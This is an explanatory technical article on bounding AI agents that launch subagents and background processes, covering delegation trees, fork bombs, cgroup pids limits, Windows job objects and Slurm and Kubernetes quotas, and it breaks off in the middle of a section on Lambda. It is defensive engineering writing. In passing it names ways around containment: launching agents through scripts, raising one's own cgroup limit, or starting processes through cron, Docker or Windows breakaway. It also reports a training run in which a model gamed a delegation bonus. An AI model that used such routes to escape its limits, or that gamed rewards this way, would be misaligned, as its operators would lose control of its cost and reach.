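# Limiting recursive delegation when AI agents launch subagents and background processes

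## How agents come to launch other agents and processes

In recursive delegation, one AI agent hands part of its task to another, which may hand part of its share to a third, and so on. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools such as a file reader or a command line and reading the results until it stops. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts. Agents can also start ordinary programs, some of which keep running after the agent has moved on to other work. Because each new agent or program may start more, one request from a person can grow into an unplanned tree of hundreds of agents and programs. Engineers therefore limit how many levels of delegation are allowed, how many agents run at once, how much they spend and what they can access. The problem predates language models. A fork bomb, a program whose copies keep starting further copies, can leave a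 computer unable to start anything else.

### The loop and the subagent

A language model only produces text. The program around it, the harness, runs the tool calls the model requests, starts subagents and enforces settings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the cycle in its developer documentation. The harness sends the model the request, the list of tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, tool calls or both, and the harness runs any calls and sends back the results. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call, and the harness returns that reply as the result.

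Each pass through the loop is a turn. In Anthropic's example, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for auth.ts. On the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. The fourth turn contains only text, so the loop ends. A developer can cap the number of turns (a cap of two would have stopped this run before the edit). Without a cap, the loop continues until the model finishes on its own, and a request like "improve this codebase" has no obvious end.

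An agent starts a subagent with an ordinary tool call. The parent writes a prompt, the harness starts a second loop with that prompt, and the loop's last message goes back to the parent. *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this process. The parent issues a brief *b*. The subagent, which sees *b* but not the parent's history, works through its own series of thoughts, actions and observations and ends with a report *r*. The parent receives that report as a single observation, *o* = *r*. Because the parent never sees the steps in between, it cannot tell a well-supported finding from an invented one unless the report includes evidence. *SearchSwarm* therefore requires subagents to cite a source address for every important conclusion.

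In *Subagents*, the programmer Willison describes an everyday case in which he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to highlight changed characters on a page of his blog that compares versions of a text. Claude Code first started a subagent to find the templates, Python code, scripts and style rules behind that page. The subagent's prompt included directories to check and keywords to look for. Seconds later, the subagent returned a summary with file names and line numbers, which the parent agent used to begin editing.

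The parent waited in this case, but it does not have to. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a subagent runs in the background by default and reports back in a later turn, so the parent can start several before the first has reported. A subagent may also have the same tool for launching agents as its parent, in which case, as Anthropic puts it, "one prompt can grow into a tree of agents".

### Background processes and the second tree

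Most shell commands finish in seconds, and the harness waits for them. But a development server never finishes, and a large build may take an hour, so harnesses let an agent run such commands in the background. Claude Code then immediately returns a task number and writes the command's output to a file that the agent can read later. According to Anthropic, Claude Code also automatically moves a command to the background when it reaches its timeout, instead of stopping it, unless the command begins with "sleep". The command then has no time limit in a local interactive terminal session, but Claude Code stops it at a limit in an unattended session.

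The process has now outlived the turn that started it. A background subagent may also finish its turn with a command still running. Claude Code cleans up any remaining processes when it exits, but other systems keep processes longer on purpose. On the cloud machines that E2B provides for running agents' code, a background command keeps running after the controlling program disconnects, until the command's timeout expires. A different program can connect later to collect the result.

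Launching agents and processes creates two trees. The harness records the tree of agents, in which each link is a handover of work. The operating system records the tree of processes, in which each link means that one running program started another. The trees do not match, because a harness can hold ten subagents as ten conversations inside one process, while a single agent may start dozens of processes by running a build tool, without handing over any work.

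An agent can also launch other agents through a script, because an agent is itself a program. For example, the command "claude -p" followed by a prompt runs Claude Code, so an agent can write a script that runs this command in a loop. A limit on calls to the harness's spawning tool does not count agents started this way. A limit on processes does count them, but it does not distinguish them from other programs, such as compilers.

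*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) presents a system in which a parent agent can launch subagents directly or through a script. It can start up to five with ordinary tool calls, which the model provider limits per turn. For larger jobs, it writes a Python script that creates one subagent per item and runs them all in parallel. The script runs as a separate process, so the per-turn limit does not apply and the method extends to thousands of subagents. One test document has 1,772 entries, each of which can get its own subagent. Every subagent has the same tools as its parent and can also write a script, so agents and processes alternate down the tree. A depth limit, three by default, stops the recursion.

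### What a limit can count

Six quantities recur in the limits engineers have tried. The last column gives their values for a tree in which every agent starts five others, down to the third level, and each subagent works for two minutes before its children start.

| Quantity | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Handovers between the root agent (depth 0) and a subagent | 3 |
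| Fan-out | Children that one agent or process starts | 5 |
| Running at once | Agents or processes alive at the same moment | 3 to 155 subagents |
| Started in total | All starts over a session or job | 155 subagents |
| Money or tokens | The price, or the amount of text, of all model calls | 155 times the average subagent, plus the root |
| Elapsed time | Clock time until the last one finishes | 6 minutes to over 5 hours |

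The total comes from a geometric series. With fan-out *b* and depth *d*, the root has

*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* = *b*(*b*^*d* − 1)/(*b* − 1)

descendants, for any *b* above 1. Fan-out 5 and depth 3 give 5 + 25 + 125 = 155. The wide ranges in the table depend on scheduling. If every parent starts its children one after another and waits for each, only three subagents are ever alive together and the job takes 310 minutes. If all of them start as early as they can, the job takes six minutes and up to 155 may be alive at the end.

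Small changes in the settings can greatly increase the total number of subagents. Allowing six children per agent instead of five raises it from 155 to 258, and keeping five children but adding a fourth level raises it to 780. A depth limit does little without a limit on fan-out. At the 1,772 children per agent in Lumer and Paul's document, three levels would permit about 5.6 billion subagents. No one would run a tree that large, but the depth limit would not prevent it. A fan-out limit alone is also insufficient, since a chain of agents that each start a single successor can continue indefinitely.

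A cap on how many subagents run at once limits how fast they can start, but not how many can start in total. If the cap is 20 and each subagent lasts two minutes, up to ten can start every minute, which is 600 an hour and 4,800 in an eight-hour night. Claude Code has a default cap of 20, and Anthropic states that the total number of subagents in a session has no limit. Such a cap protects the machine and the provider's servers from a sudden load, but for the person paying, its main benefit is time to notice the growing bill.

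A spending limit is closer to what that person cares about, and it works for a delegation tree of any shape. But a harness can calculate the cost of a model's reply only after the reply arrives, so spending can exceed the limit by the cost of that reply plus whatever other subagents spend before they stop. A token budget also won't stop a forgotten server or a script stuck in a loop, because neither calls a model. A time limit stops both, but it may also kill a build that needed another ten minutes.

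### What delegation buys, and at what price

Developers resist forbidding subagents from starting anything, the simplest way to avoid runaway trees, because delegation solves two problems. First, a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, tops out at around a million tokens (fragments of words), and Willison notes that benchmark results are often better below 200,000. A subagent can read dozens of files in its own fresh window and return one page. Second, delegation saves time, since independent subtasks that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) recommends multiple agents for both speed and quality, and advises developers to tell the model when to use them so that the extra tokens go where they improve the result.

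In June 2025, Anthropic published early figures on the multi-agent system behind its Research feature. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quoted the account at length and wrote that it had overcome his scepticism about such systems. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test of research tasks. Asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the multi-agent system found the answers and the single agent failed. A single agent used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and the multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. The comparison therefore combines the effect of dividing the work better with that of using nearly four times as many tokens. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries, and Anthropic's main remedy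 at the time was to rewrite the prompts.

Lumer and Paul compared their recursive system with an earlier coding agent, both running GPT-5, on 199 questions about documents of up to four million tokens. The recursive system scored 81.36% and the coding agent 71.75%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 4.2 to 14.8 points. However, they took the baseline from another team's publication and did not measure tokens or running time, so it is unknown how much more of either the gain required. They also did not vary the depth, so it is unclear whether the gain needs recursion or only a single layer of subagents. Lan and colleagues achieved a large gain with one layer. They gave their subagents no spawning tool and raised DeepSeek V3.2's score from 47.7 to 57.7 on 200 hard web-search questions. Giving the main agent the tool added 2.3 points, and the rest came with instructions on when to delegate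 and how to brief subagents and report results.

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of delegation. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to train small open models once as single agents and once as agents that can start copies of themselves. The steps and times in the table cover only tasks on which both versions had some success.

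| Task | Single agent | Recursive agent | Steps | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard crafting puzzles | 20% solved | 88% solved | 2.8 times as many | 2.5 times faster |
| Questions on long transcripts | 0.203 average score | 0.320 average score | 8.7 times as many | 14 times slower |
| Web research | 24% solved | 40% solved | 23 times as many | 18 times slower |

In the crafting puzzles, which split into independent parts, 84% of subagent launches ran in parallel. In web research, where each finding leads to the next query, under 2% of launches did. Delegation improved answers on all three tasks but saved time only where the work could run in parallel. The useful depth also differed. Nearly all successful runs on the transcripts used a single layer of subagents, while the web questions that only the recursive agent solved took four layers. A depth limit of one would therefore barely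 hurt results on the transcripts but would hurt them a fair amount on the web questions.

The same experiments show how training can teach a model to launch too many subagents. To encourage delegation, Gandhi and colleagues added a bonus of 0.4 times the share of an agent's children that succeeded. In a comparison run, they based the bonus on the number of successful children instead. Ten successful trivial subtasks could then earn 4 points, while solving the actual task earned 1. The model launched more and more subagents on easy, unnecessary work until its success rate collapsed. How readily a model delegates therefore depends on its training and can change between releases. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models, and advises developers to set hard limits in addition to any prompt instructions, because instructions influence the model's behavior but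 don't enforce a limit.

The number of agents is only one source of problems in such a tree. Every handover also raises three questions, whether the child is a subagent or a Linux process. The first is whether the child may do everything its parent could, or less. The second is whether parent and child share one budget or each get a copy. If a $10 limit is copied to the root and its 155 descendants, the tree can spend $1,560. The third is responsibility. If an agent three handovers down deletes a file, can anyone trace the deletion to the person who made the original request, when each parent received only a final report?

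## Linux process limits and the fork bomb

On Linux, a parent process and its children can share one process limit. Since 2015, an administrator has been able to put a program in a group and limit how many processes the group may hold. Any process the program starts joins the same group, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, counts it against that group and every group above it. A child group can have its own limit, but it still cannot exceed its parent's. An older limit counts processes by user account, which suits agents poorly because an agent often runs under its owner's account.

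### How a fork bomb fills a machine

A Linux program starts another program in two steps. It first calls fork, which copies the process. The copy, or child, has its own process number (PID) and memory, and both processes continue from the same point in the code. According to the manual page *fork(2)*, fork returns the child's PID in the parent and 0 in the child, so the code can take a different path in each. The child then usually calls exec, which replaces the copied program with a new one. When an agent asks for a test run, the harness forks, the child becomes a shell, and the shell starts the test program in the same way.

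Forking a process takes little time or memory. Parent and child share the same pages of memory, and the kernel copies a page only when one of them writes to it. To fork, the kernel creates little more than a new set of page tables (its index of a process's memory) and a record for the new process.

A fork bomb is a loop that calls fork and never stops. One process becomes two, both run the loop, and the two become four. After *n* rounds there are 2^*n* copies. A system with 32,768 process IDs, a common default, runs out after fifteen rounds, and a system with a thousand times as many would last only ten rounds longer. A well-known version is one line of shell code that defines a function that calls itself twice in the background. An agent can also create a fork bomb by accident if it writes a script that ends up starting itself.

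Once process numbers run out, fork fails for every program on the machine. It returns −1, creates no child and sets the error EAGAIN, which shells print as "Resource temporarily unavailable". Four limits can cause this error: the user's process limit, the kernel's system-wide thread limit, the highest PID the kernel will assign, and the limit on the process's control group. Memory limits are a weak defence because copies that share memory use little of it. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's reference documentation, explains that a fork bomb will probably exhaust the process numbers before it reaches a memory limit.

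To end a fork bomb, an administrator has to stop all the copies from forking before killing them, or kill them all in one operation. Killing them one at a time does not work because the remaining copies are still calling fork, and the next successful call replaces the copy that died. Even killing half of them at once sets the bomb back by only one round of forking. Killing a parent also leaves its children running. The administrator may not even be able to start killing copies, because most tools that list or stop processes are themselves programs that the shell cannot launch while fork is failing.

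### Why a limit per user suits agents poorly

The older defence is RLIMIT_NPROC, which users set in the shell with the command "ulimit -u" followed by a number. According to the manual page *getrlimit(2)*, fork fails if the number of processes that belong to the caller's user ID is already at or above the caller's limit. On Linux the count includes threads, the parallel strands of work inside a process, so one browser can add hundreds to the count.

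Each process has its own copy of the limit and passes it on to its children. An unprivileged process can lower the ceiling on its limit but cannot raise it again. An owner can therefore set a limit in a terminal and start an agent there, and neither the agent nor anything it forks can undo it.

The count, however, covers everything the user runs. Suppose the owner's desktop, browser and editor have 300 threads, and the owner starts an agent with a limit of 400. The agent can start 100 more. If the browser then opens another 60, the agent has 40 left, and a build that worked earlier may fail. A second agent with the same limit would share the remaining threads with the first, because both count toward the same total. With a limit of 250, the agent could not start anything, since the owner's other programs already exceed it.

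If the owner leaves the account's usual process limit in place, a fork bomb in the agent's shell uses up the entire allowance, and the owner's other programs hit the same limit. The rest of the machine keeps working, but the owner cannot open a terminal to deal with it.

The kernel does not enforce the limit on processes that run as root (the administrator account) or hold the administrative privilege CAP_SYS_ADMIN or CAP_SYS_RESOURCE. An agent that runs as root, or that can run commands as root through sudo, can fork until it reaches some other limit. Giving each agent its own ordinary account would fix the counting problem, but it would also mean managing an account for each agent.

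### Counting a whole group

Sarai (2015) proposed a process limit for control groups, or cgroups, in *add nproc cgroup subsystem*, arguing that the old setting could limit only process trees. Child processes do inherit the old setting, but the kernel compares it with a count for the whole user account. The new limit became the pids controller, which requires Linux kernel 4.3 or later, according to a Docker security checklist that Tenable publishes.

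Cgroups form a tree, and every process belongs to exactly one of them. They look like directories. An administrator creates a group by making a directory and moves a process into it by writing the PID to a file named cgroup.procs. From then on, a new process starts out in the group of the process that forked it. Two more files control the count:

- pids.max holds the limit.
- pids.current holds the number of processes and threads now in the group and all groups below it.

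Sarai's original code for the controller, in *cgroup*, checks the limit by walking up the tree of groups. When a process calls fork, the kernel adds one to its group's counter and compares the result with that group's limit, then does the same for each parent group up to the top. If any counter exceeds its limit, the kernel undoes its additions and fork fails with EAGAIN. The limit also applies to root, but a root process with access to the cgroup files can get around it by writing a larger number into pids.max.

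The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* page gives an example with two nested groups, parent and child. The administrator sets the parent's limit to 2, leaves the child without a limit and moves a shell into the parent. Reading `pids.current` with `cat` gives 2, counting the shell and `cat` itself. The administrator then tries a command that needs a second shell to start two programs. The two shells already fill the group, so the next fork fails.

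The administrator next moves the shell into the child group, where pids.max is set to "max" (no limit). The same command fails again because the shell still counts towards the parent's total. A process is always bound by the strictest limit set on its own group or any group above it. Finally, the administrator lowers the parent's limit to 1 and then to 0. In both cases, the shell keeps running but cannot start any programs.

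With the limit at 0 and one shell running, the group is over its limit. A group can also exceed its limit when an administrator moves processes into it, because the kernel applies the limit only to fork. Sarai designed it this way because, in the newer version of cgroups, moving a process into a group cannot fail. Moving a process into a child group does not exempt it from the limits of the groups above, because it still counts in the parent.

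Like a cap on running subagents, the pids limit restricts how many processes exist at once. A process that exits frees its place, so the limit does not restrict the total number started. A chain in which each process starts a successor and then exits needs only two places at a time. The controller also records the group's peak number of processes and how often the group has hit the limit. These figures can help an owner choose a limit for the next run, but neither measures the total number of processes started.

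### What the defaults allow

A new cgroup has no process limit, so the software that creates it has to set one. On most Linux distributions that software is systemd, which starts and supervises services. It puts each service in its own cgroup and each user's sessions in another, and its TasksMax setting determines the value of pids.max, the cgroup's process limit.

Choosing a default limit has proved difficult. Version 228 of systemd set it at 512 tasks per service. According to openSUSE's documentation, no single value suited every use. In a bug report to Arch Linux, a user complained that 512 was too low for most containers, which are isolated environments that each run their own programs. All the processes in a container counted toward the limit of the service that had started it, so starting a thousand trivial commands inside produced a stream of fork errors. The proposed fix was to remove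 the limit.

Later versions of systemd set the limit as a percentage of the kernel's maximum. The systemd developers' default is 15% per service, and SUSE's *Kernel control groups* page gives 33% for all of a user's sessions combined. Distributions can change these values. An AlmaLinux patch raises the limit per service to 80%, and SUSE's *Understanding Kernel Control Groups* (2026) states that its server edition removes the limits for both services and users to support demanding workloads. SUSE acknowledges that this leaves the system open to exhaustion and recommends explicit limits for exposed services.

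Docker, the most widely used container program, also sets no limit unless the user sets `--pids-limit`, as Datadog warns in its security rules. Podman, a similar program, has a default limit of 2,048 processes. The table gives the defaults for a kernel with 32,768 process numbers.

| Where the agent runs | Processes and threads allowed by default |
|---|---|
| A new cgroup | No limit |
| A systemd service, developers' default | 4,915 |
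| One user's sessions under systemd, developers' default | About 10,800 |
| A service on AlmaLinux | 26,214 |
| A service or user session on SUSE's server edition | No limit |
| A Docker container | No limit |
| A Podman container | 2,048 |

When a user starts an agent from a terminal, the limit for that user's sessions applies to it. With a limit of 10,800, a fork bomb leaves enough process numbers for an administrator to log in under another account and clean up, but it makes the user's own session useless. The limit is also far too high to stop an agent from starting 300 copies of a test program by mistake.

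A lower limit works well even against a deliberate attack. Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 4* (2023) describes a test that ran the one-line fork bomb inside a Docker container limited to ten processes. The container quickly reached the limit and began printing errors, while the host stayed responsive. Ten processes would be too few for most coding agents, since a parallel build alone can exceed that number.

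### Dividing a limit among several agents

Suppose a harness runs two subagents in separate cgroups inside a parent cgroup for the whole job. The parent is limited to 100 processes and each subagent's cgroup to 60. The kernel accepts this configuration even though the two subagent limits add up to 120. If one subagent has 60 processes and the other has 40, the second is still below its own limit, but the kernel refuses its next fork because that would bring the job to 101.

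Heo distinguishes limits, which may add up to more than the parent has, as in this example, from allocations, which may not. If the 60s were allocations, the kernel would have to reject the second one, because only 40 of the job's 100 would remain. Limits therefore default to infinity and allocations to zero. The pids controller offers only limits. Exclusive processor cores are closer to an allocation, since the kernel will not let a parent group give the same exclusive core to two children.

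Limits make better use of the machine than allocations, because one subagent can use capacity that the other leaves idle. However, they do not guarantee each subagent a share. A subagent may fail because its sibling started too many processes, and the error message will not identify that cause. Allocations would guarantee each subagent its share, but any unused share would be wasted. In both schemes, the parent's total holds however many children there are. As long as the job's own limit stayed at 100, giving each of 155 subagents a limit of 100 would not let the tree run 15,500 processes.

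An administrator can also hand part of the cgroup tree to an ordinary user, which Heo calls delegation. The user gets write access to a directory and three files in it, which lets them create groups inside, move processes between those groups and divide resources among them. The administrator keeps control of the directory's own limits, including pids.max. The user can't move a process out of the subtree, because that requires write access to the nearest group that contains both the old and new locations.

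This arrangement would suit an agent, with the owner as administrator and the agent's account as the user. It is much weaker when the agent runs under the same account that controls the subtree, because the agent then has its owner's write access and could raise the limit on its own group or move a process to a neighboring group. Only the limits above the subtree would still hold. Limits inside the subtree then protect against accidents, but not against an agent that is trying to get around them. SUSE's server edition doesn't make the pids controller available to user sessions unless an administrator changes a configuration file.

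None of these settings limits the depth of a process tree. The kernel can limit the depth of the cgroup tree with cgroup.max.depth, and the number of groups below a given one with cgroup.max.descendants. Both are unlimited by default. If a harness created a group for every subagent inside its parent's group, a maximum depth of 3 would stop a fourth level of delegation. But the kernel does not create a group when a process forks, so agents launched from a script with "claude -p" would all share the group of the agent that ran the script, and the depth limit would never apply to them.

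### Killing everything an agent started

A background process can outlive its parent, and some programs do this deliberately. A process typically becomes a daemon, a program that runs independently in the background, by forking and then exiting while its child continues. The kernel assigns the child a new parent, normally the first process on the system, so a search of the process tree below the agent will miss it. The kernel can signal a child when its parent dies, but only if the child has enabled this setting, and fork clears the setting in every new copy.

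Daemons do not leave their cgroup, however. A process enters a cgroup when it starts and stays there, even if its parent dies, until someone writes its PID to another cgroup's cgroup.procs file. The daemon therefore still counts in pids.current and falls under the cgroup's limit. Windows has a similar kind of group, the job object.

Cgroups also provide a way to stop a fork bomb. Kerrisk (2023), in *Control Groups (cgroups)*, describes the file cgroup.kill, added in Linux 5.14 in 2021. Writing "1" to it kills every process in the group and in all groups below it. According to Heo, the kernel handles processes that fork during the operation and prevents others from moving out, so no copy survives to restart the bomb. A second file, cgroup.freeze, pauses all the processes instead. An owner who isn't sure what an agent has started can freeze the group, look through the process list, and then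 resume or kill the processes.

The command has to come from outside the group. In a demonstration, Kerrisk set a limit of five processes and started background commands from a shell in the group. Four started, and the shell tried several times to start the fifth before giving up. Kerrisk had to read the process count from a different shell because the first could not start another program. A harness that cleans up after its agents therefore needs to run in a separate group from their commands, so that it can still start processes when they reach the limit and does not kill itself along with them.

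The harness can also check whether any processes are still running in an agent's group. Each group has a file that shows whether the group or any group below it contains a live process, and the kernel can notify a program when this changes. If an agent reports that it has finished but its group isn't empty, a server or script is still running.

Because a child process starts in its parent's cgroup, an agent can also start a process outside its own cgroup through a program that runs elsewhere. If the agent schedules a command with cron, the standard Linux timer service, cron forks the process, which starts in cron's cgroup. Likewise, a container that the agent requests from Docker runs under Docker's background service. Killing the agent's cgroup leaves both running. To prevent this, an administrator has to deny the agent access to such services.

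### Coding agents under cgroups

Killing an agent's entire group does more harm than killing an ordinary program. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentCgroup* that it also destroys the conversation the agent has built up, and that a restarted agent may take a different approach. When they ran Claude Code three times on the same task, the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three entirely different solutions.

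The study measured 144 runs on software repair tasks, 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 with GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran locally. Each run had its own container without resource limits, and the study recorded processor and memory use every second. Starting containers and running tools took 55–60% of the total time, and waiting for the model took the rest. The harness itself used a steady 185 MB of memory, approximately. Commands such as test runs raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB, often for only a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB.

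A single memory limit for the container fits this pattern badly. A limit set at peak use leaves over 90% of the reserved memory unused, while one set at average use causes the kernel to kill processes during ordinary test runs. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave each tool call its own cgroup inside the agent's cgroup. A small wrapper around the shell creates the cgroup when a command starts and removes it when the command exits. This makes it possible to limit or stop one command while the agent continues.

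The design does not address commands that leave processes running. If a tool call starts a development server in the background, the command exits but the server stays in its group, and the kernel cannot remove a group that contains a live process. The wrapper would have to keep the group, kill the server or move the server to another group. Keeping the group is useful for limiting background processes because it identifies the command that started the server.

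When memory runs short, the system slows down or freezes low-priority work before killing anything. If it has to kill a command, it adds a plain-language explanation to the command's error output, with the peak memory use and a suggestion to try something smaller. The agent reads this as part of the tool result and can change its approach.

Zheng and colleagues tested the memory controls by replaying recorded memory use from three sessions at fifty times the original speed. The sessions needed about 1,233 MB, but only 1,100 MB was available. The kernel killed one session without the new controls, while all three finished with them. Slowing processes down can therefore replace killing them when the shortage is small. No live agent took part, so the test did not measure whether agents respond sensibly to the explanations.

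The study covers processor time and memory but not process counts, so it offers no direct guidance on what pids.max should be for a coding agent. Its data on repeated commands are still relevant. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in one case 56 times. An agent that hits a process limit sees the message "Resource temporarily unavailable", which suggests that retrying might work, but retrying won't help if the agent's own forgotten background processes are filling the group. An explanation that names the limit and lists what is still running, like the one Zheng and colleagues provide for memory, would probably help here too.

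### What the kernel does not count

The kernel can limit a group's processor time, memory, disk traffic, process count and use of certain hardware. It has no controller for model tokens, calls to remote services or money. Subagents that run inside the harness's own process can each send a million tokens to a model provider without starting another process. The kernel handles this network traffic but has no information about what the provider charges.

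Linux process controls also do not cover work on other machines. An agent can rent a cloud server with a command that runs for a second and exits, after which the process count returns to its earlier value. Writing to cgroup.kill has no effect on the server because it runs under a different kernel. The server continues to cost money until someone shuts it down.

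## Job quotas in Windows, batch schedulers and serverless functions

Linux process limits don't count what a job has used since it started or anything it has launched on other machines. Windows can limit the total processor time of a group of processes. Slurm, a scheduler for computing clusters, can do the same for a whole research group across many machines. Amazon's Lambda service attaches a counter to each request, and the counter travels with the request between machines.

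### Windows job objects

A Windows job object is a group of processes that a program can limit, measure and end together, much like a cgroup. A program creates an empty job and assigns a process to it. According to Microsoft's *Job Objects*, nothing can remove the process from the job after that, and its children join the same job by default.

A job's active-process limit caps how many of its processes can exist at once. Linux refuses a fork that would exceed its limit, whereas Windows terminates the process that would take the job over, as Microsoft's *JOBOBJECT_BASIC_LIMIT_INFORMATION structure (winnt.h)* explains. The terminated process still counts toward the limit until every program with a handle to it (a reference for controlling it) has closed the handle. A harness that leaves its handle open cannot add another process to the job.

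Windows also keeps totals that the Linux process controller does not. Microsoft's *JOBOBJECT_BASIC_ACCOUNTING_INFORMATION structure (winnt.h)* lists the number of processes the job has had over its lifetime, the number active now and the number that Windows terminated for breaking a limit. Windows has no setting that caps the lifetime number. A harness could check that number every second and end the job when it reaches 500, but a fork bomb could start many more processes between two checks.

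Windows can, by contrast, cap a job's total processor time. It adds up the time that all the job's processes have spent running their own code and, by default, terminates every process once the sum passes the limit. Four busy processes would use up a one-hour limit in fifteen minutes. A chain of short-lived processes can stay under a process limit but would eventually reach the time limit. A forgotten, idle server uses almost no processor time, so it could run for weeks.

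Memory limits can apply to the whole job, to each process, or both. In Microsoft's example, a job has a limit of 100 MB in total and 10 MB per process. If ten processes each use their full 10 MB, no memory is left for an eleventh. Starting more children therefore splits the same total among more processes.

#### Ending a job and leaving it

A job can also clean up after a harness that crashes. With the kill-on-close setting, Windows terminates every process in the job when the last handle to the job closes, and it closes a program's handles when the program ends for any reason. Microsoft's *Destroying all child processes (and grandchildren) when the parent exits* (2013) uses this to end all of a parent's descendants along with it. The method fails if a child inherits a copy of the job handle, because the harness's handle is then no longer the last one. On Linux, a program outside the cgroup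 must still be running to write to cgroup.kill.

Whoever sets up the job can let child processes run outside it, which Microsoft calls breakaway. One setting lets a child run outside the job only if the program that creates it requests this with a special flag. The other, "silent breakaway", puts every child outside the job automatically. Silent breakaway makes the job almost useless for limiting an agent, because the job then covers the shell that the harness started but not the programs that the shell starts.

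Breakaway exists partly because some programs need jobs of their own. Before Windows 8, a process could belong to only one job, so a program already running in a job could not put its children in a new one. Windows now allows nested jobs. According to Microsoft's *Nested Jobs*, a new process joins its parent's job and every job that contains it, and the outer job's resource accounting includes the processes in its inner jobs. An inner job can have a stricter memory limit than the outer one but not a looser one. Microsoft's list of limits that follow this rule does not mention the active-process limit, but a new process should also count toward the outer job's active-process limit because it belongs to that job.

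When jobs are nested, a child process that breaks away leaves the innermost job first and then each job around it, until it reaches one that forbids breakaway. A harness can therefore run its agents in an outer job that forbids breakaway, and the programs inside can still manage inner jobs as they like.

Even when every job forbids breakaway, a process can start others outside its job through Win32_Process.Create, part of Windows' management interface. Cron allows a similar workaround on Linux.

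A harness can at least watch for new processes. Microsoft's *How can I detect if one of my helper processes is launching* (2025) explains how to detect whether plug-ins start child processes: put the plug-ins' host process in a job and listen for the job's messages, which report each new process and each exit. The harness's record may still have gaps, because Microsoft does not guarantee that these messages arrive, and a very short-lived process may be gone before the harness can look up what it was.

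### Slurm and its tree of accounts

On a research cluster, users submit jobs to Slurm. A job is a script with a request for processors, memory and time, and Slurm queues it until machines are free. A running job can submit more jobs with the same command a person would use. An agent's job can therefore grow into a tree spread over hundreds of machines, and no single kernel tracks more than part of it.

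Slurm therefore attaches its limits to accounts instead of processes. A group's computing use is recorded against its account. Accounts form a tree with users as the leaves, and an administrator can set limits at any point in it. SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, explains in *Apply user resource throttling limits to all users* (2019) that an account can also have default limits, so nobody has to configure each new user. Limits whose names begin with "Grp" cover everything at or below the point where the administrator sets them. SchedMD's *Resource Limits* defines four that are relevant to runaway jobs.

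| Limit | What it counts across the group | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GrpJobs | Jobs running now | New jobs wait in the queue |
| GrpSubmitJobs | Jobs waiting or running now | Slurm rejects new submissions |
| GrpTRESRunMins | Minutes set aside for running jobs, based on their time limits | New jobs wait |
| GrpTRESMins | Minutes used so far, for example of processor time | Slurm kills running jobs and starts no more |

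Suppose a lab's account has a GrpSubmitJobs limit of 100 and contains two project accounts. Ana works in the first project, and her own limit is 500 jobs. A colleague in the second project already has 20 jobs in the system. Ana's agent submits one job, which submits five, and each of those submits five more. If none has finished, the lab now has 1 + 5 + 25 + 20 = 51 jobs. The 25 newest jobs then try to submit 125 more, five each. Slurm accepts 49, which brings the lab to its limit of 100, and rejects the other 76.

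Ana's limit of 500 makes no difference. For most settings, Slurm uses the first value it finds on the way up from the user, so a user's own value overrides the account's. Group limits are an exception, and a strict limit on an account applies even if the user below it has a looser one. The account's limit also causes Slurm to reject the colleague's submissions.

Like a process limit, the submission limit does not stop the tree permanently, because each job that finishes makes room for another. The cap on minutes used prevents this because finished jobs still count toward it. If each of Ana's jobs keeps four processors busy for 30 minutes, it uses 120 processor-minutes. If the lab has a GrpTRESMins limit of 24,000 processor-minutes and the colleague has already used 6,000, the remaining 18,000 would be enough for 150 of Ana's jobs, whether they ran as a wide tree or a long chain.

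When the lab reaches that cap, Slurm kills all of the lab's running jobs that use processors, including the colleague's. An administrator can avoid this by setting the "safe" option, which makes Slurm start a job only if the account has enough minutes left for it to finish. A job that requests four processors for an hour then needs 240 processor-minutes left in the account, even if it will finish in half the time. Slurm can check this in advance because jobs have time limits.

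Past use also fades from Slurm's records. The recorded minutes shrink by half over a period that the administrator chooses, so the group can run jobs again later. If the half-life is *h* and the cap is *C*, steady use at a rate *r* settles at a recorded total of *rh*/ln 2, and the group can keep going forever as long as

*r* ≤ *C* ln 2 / *h*.

With a cap of 24,000 minutes and a half-life of one week, the lab can use about 2,380 processor-minutes a day indefinitely, enough for nearly 20 of Ana's jobs daily. The cap therefore limits the long-run rate of use, and an endless chain of small jobs could stay below it. An administrator can set a fixed lifetime budget by putting the limit on a "quality of service" (a set of rules that a job runs under) and turning off the fading there.

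None of these limits applies until an administrator enables enforcement. A user with several accounts may also be able to submit jobs under a different one, so only a limit on an account above them all would cover everything that user's agent submits.

### Kubernetes quotas

Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster, also gives a group one shared quota. The quota applies to the group's namespace, a named section of the cluster. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* describes limits on a namespace's total processors, memory and graphics chips, and on the number of objects of each kind. It suggests limiting the number of Jobs, in case a badly configured timer creates too many. Kubernetes rejects any request that would exceed the quota and names the limit in the error message.

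Namespaces do not nest, so they have no equivalent of the lab account above its projects. The processor and memory quotas count only pods (groups of containers) that have not finished. They do not add up minutes used, as Slurm does, so a chain of short jobs can continue indefinitely if something deletes the finished ones. Lowering a quota leaves existing pods running, so an owner who discovers a runaway tree still has to delete it.

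### Lambda and the counter that travels

AWS Lambda, an Amazon cloud service, lets customers upload a function and run it without managing a server. Lambda runs the function whenever a certain event occurs, such as a new message in a queue. Each run may be on a different machine and usually ends within seconds. A process tree cannot connect these runs, because the first has typically ended before the next begins.

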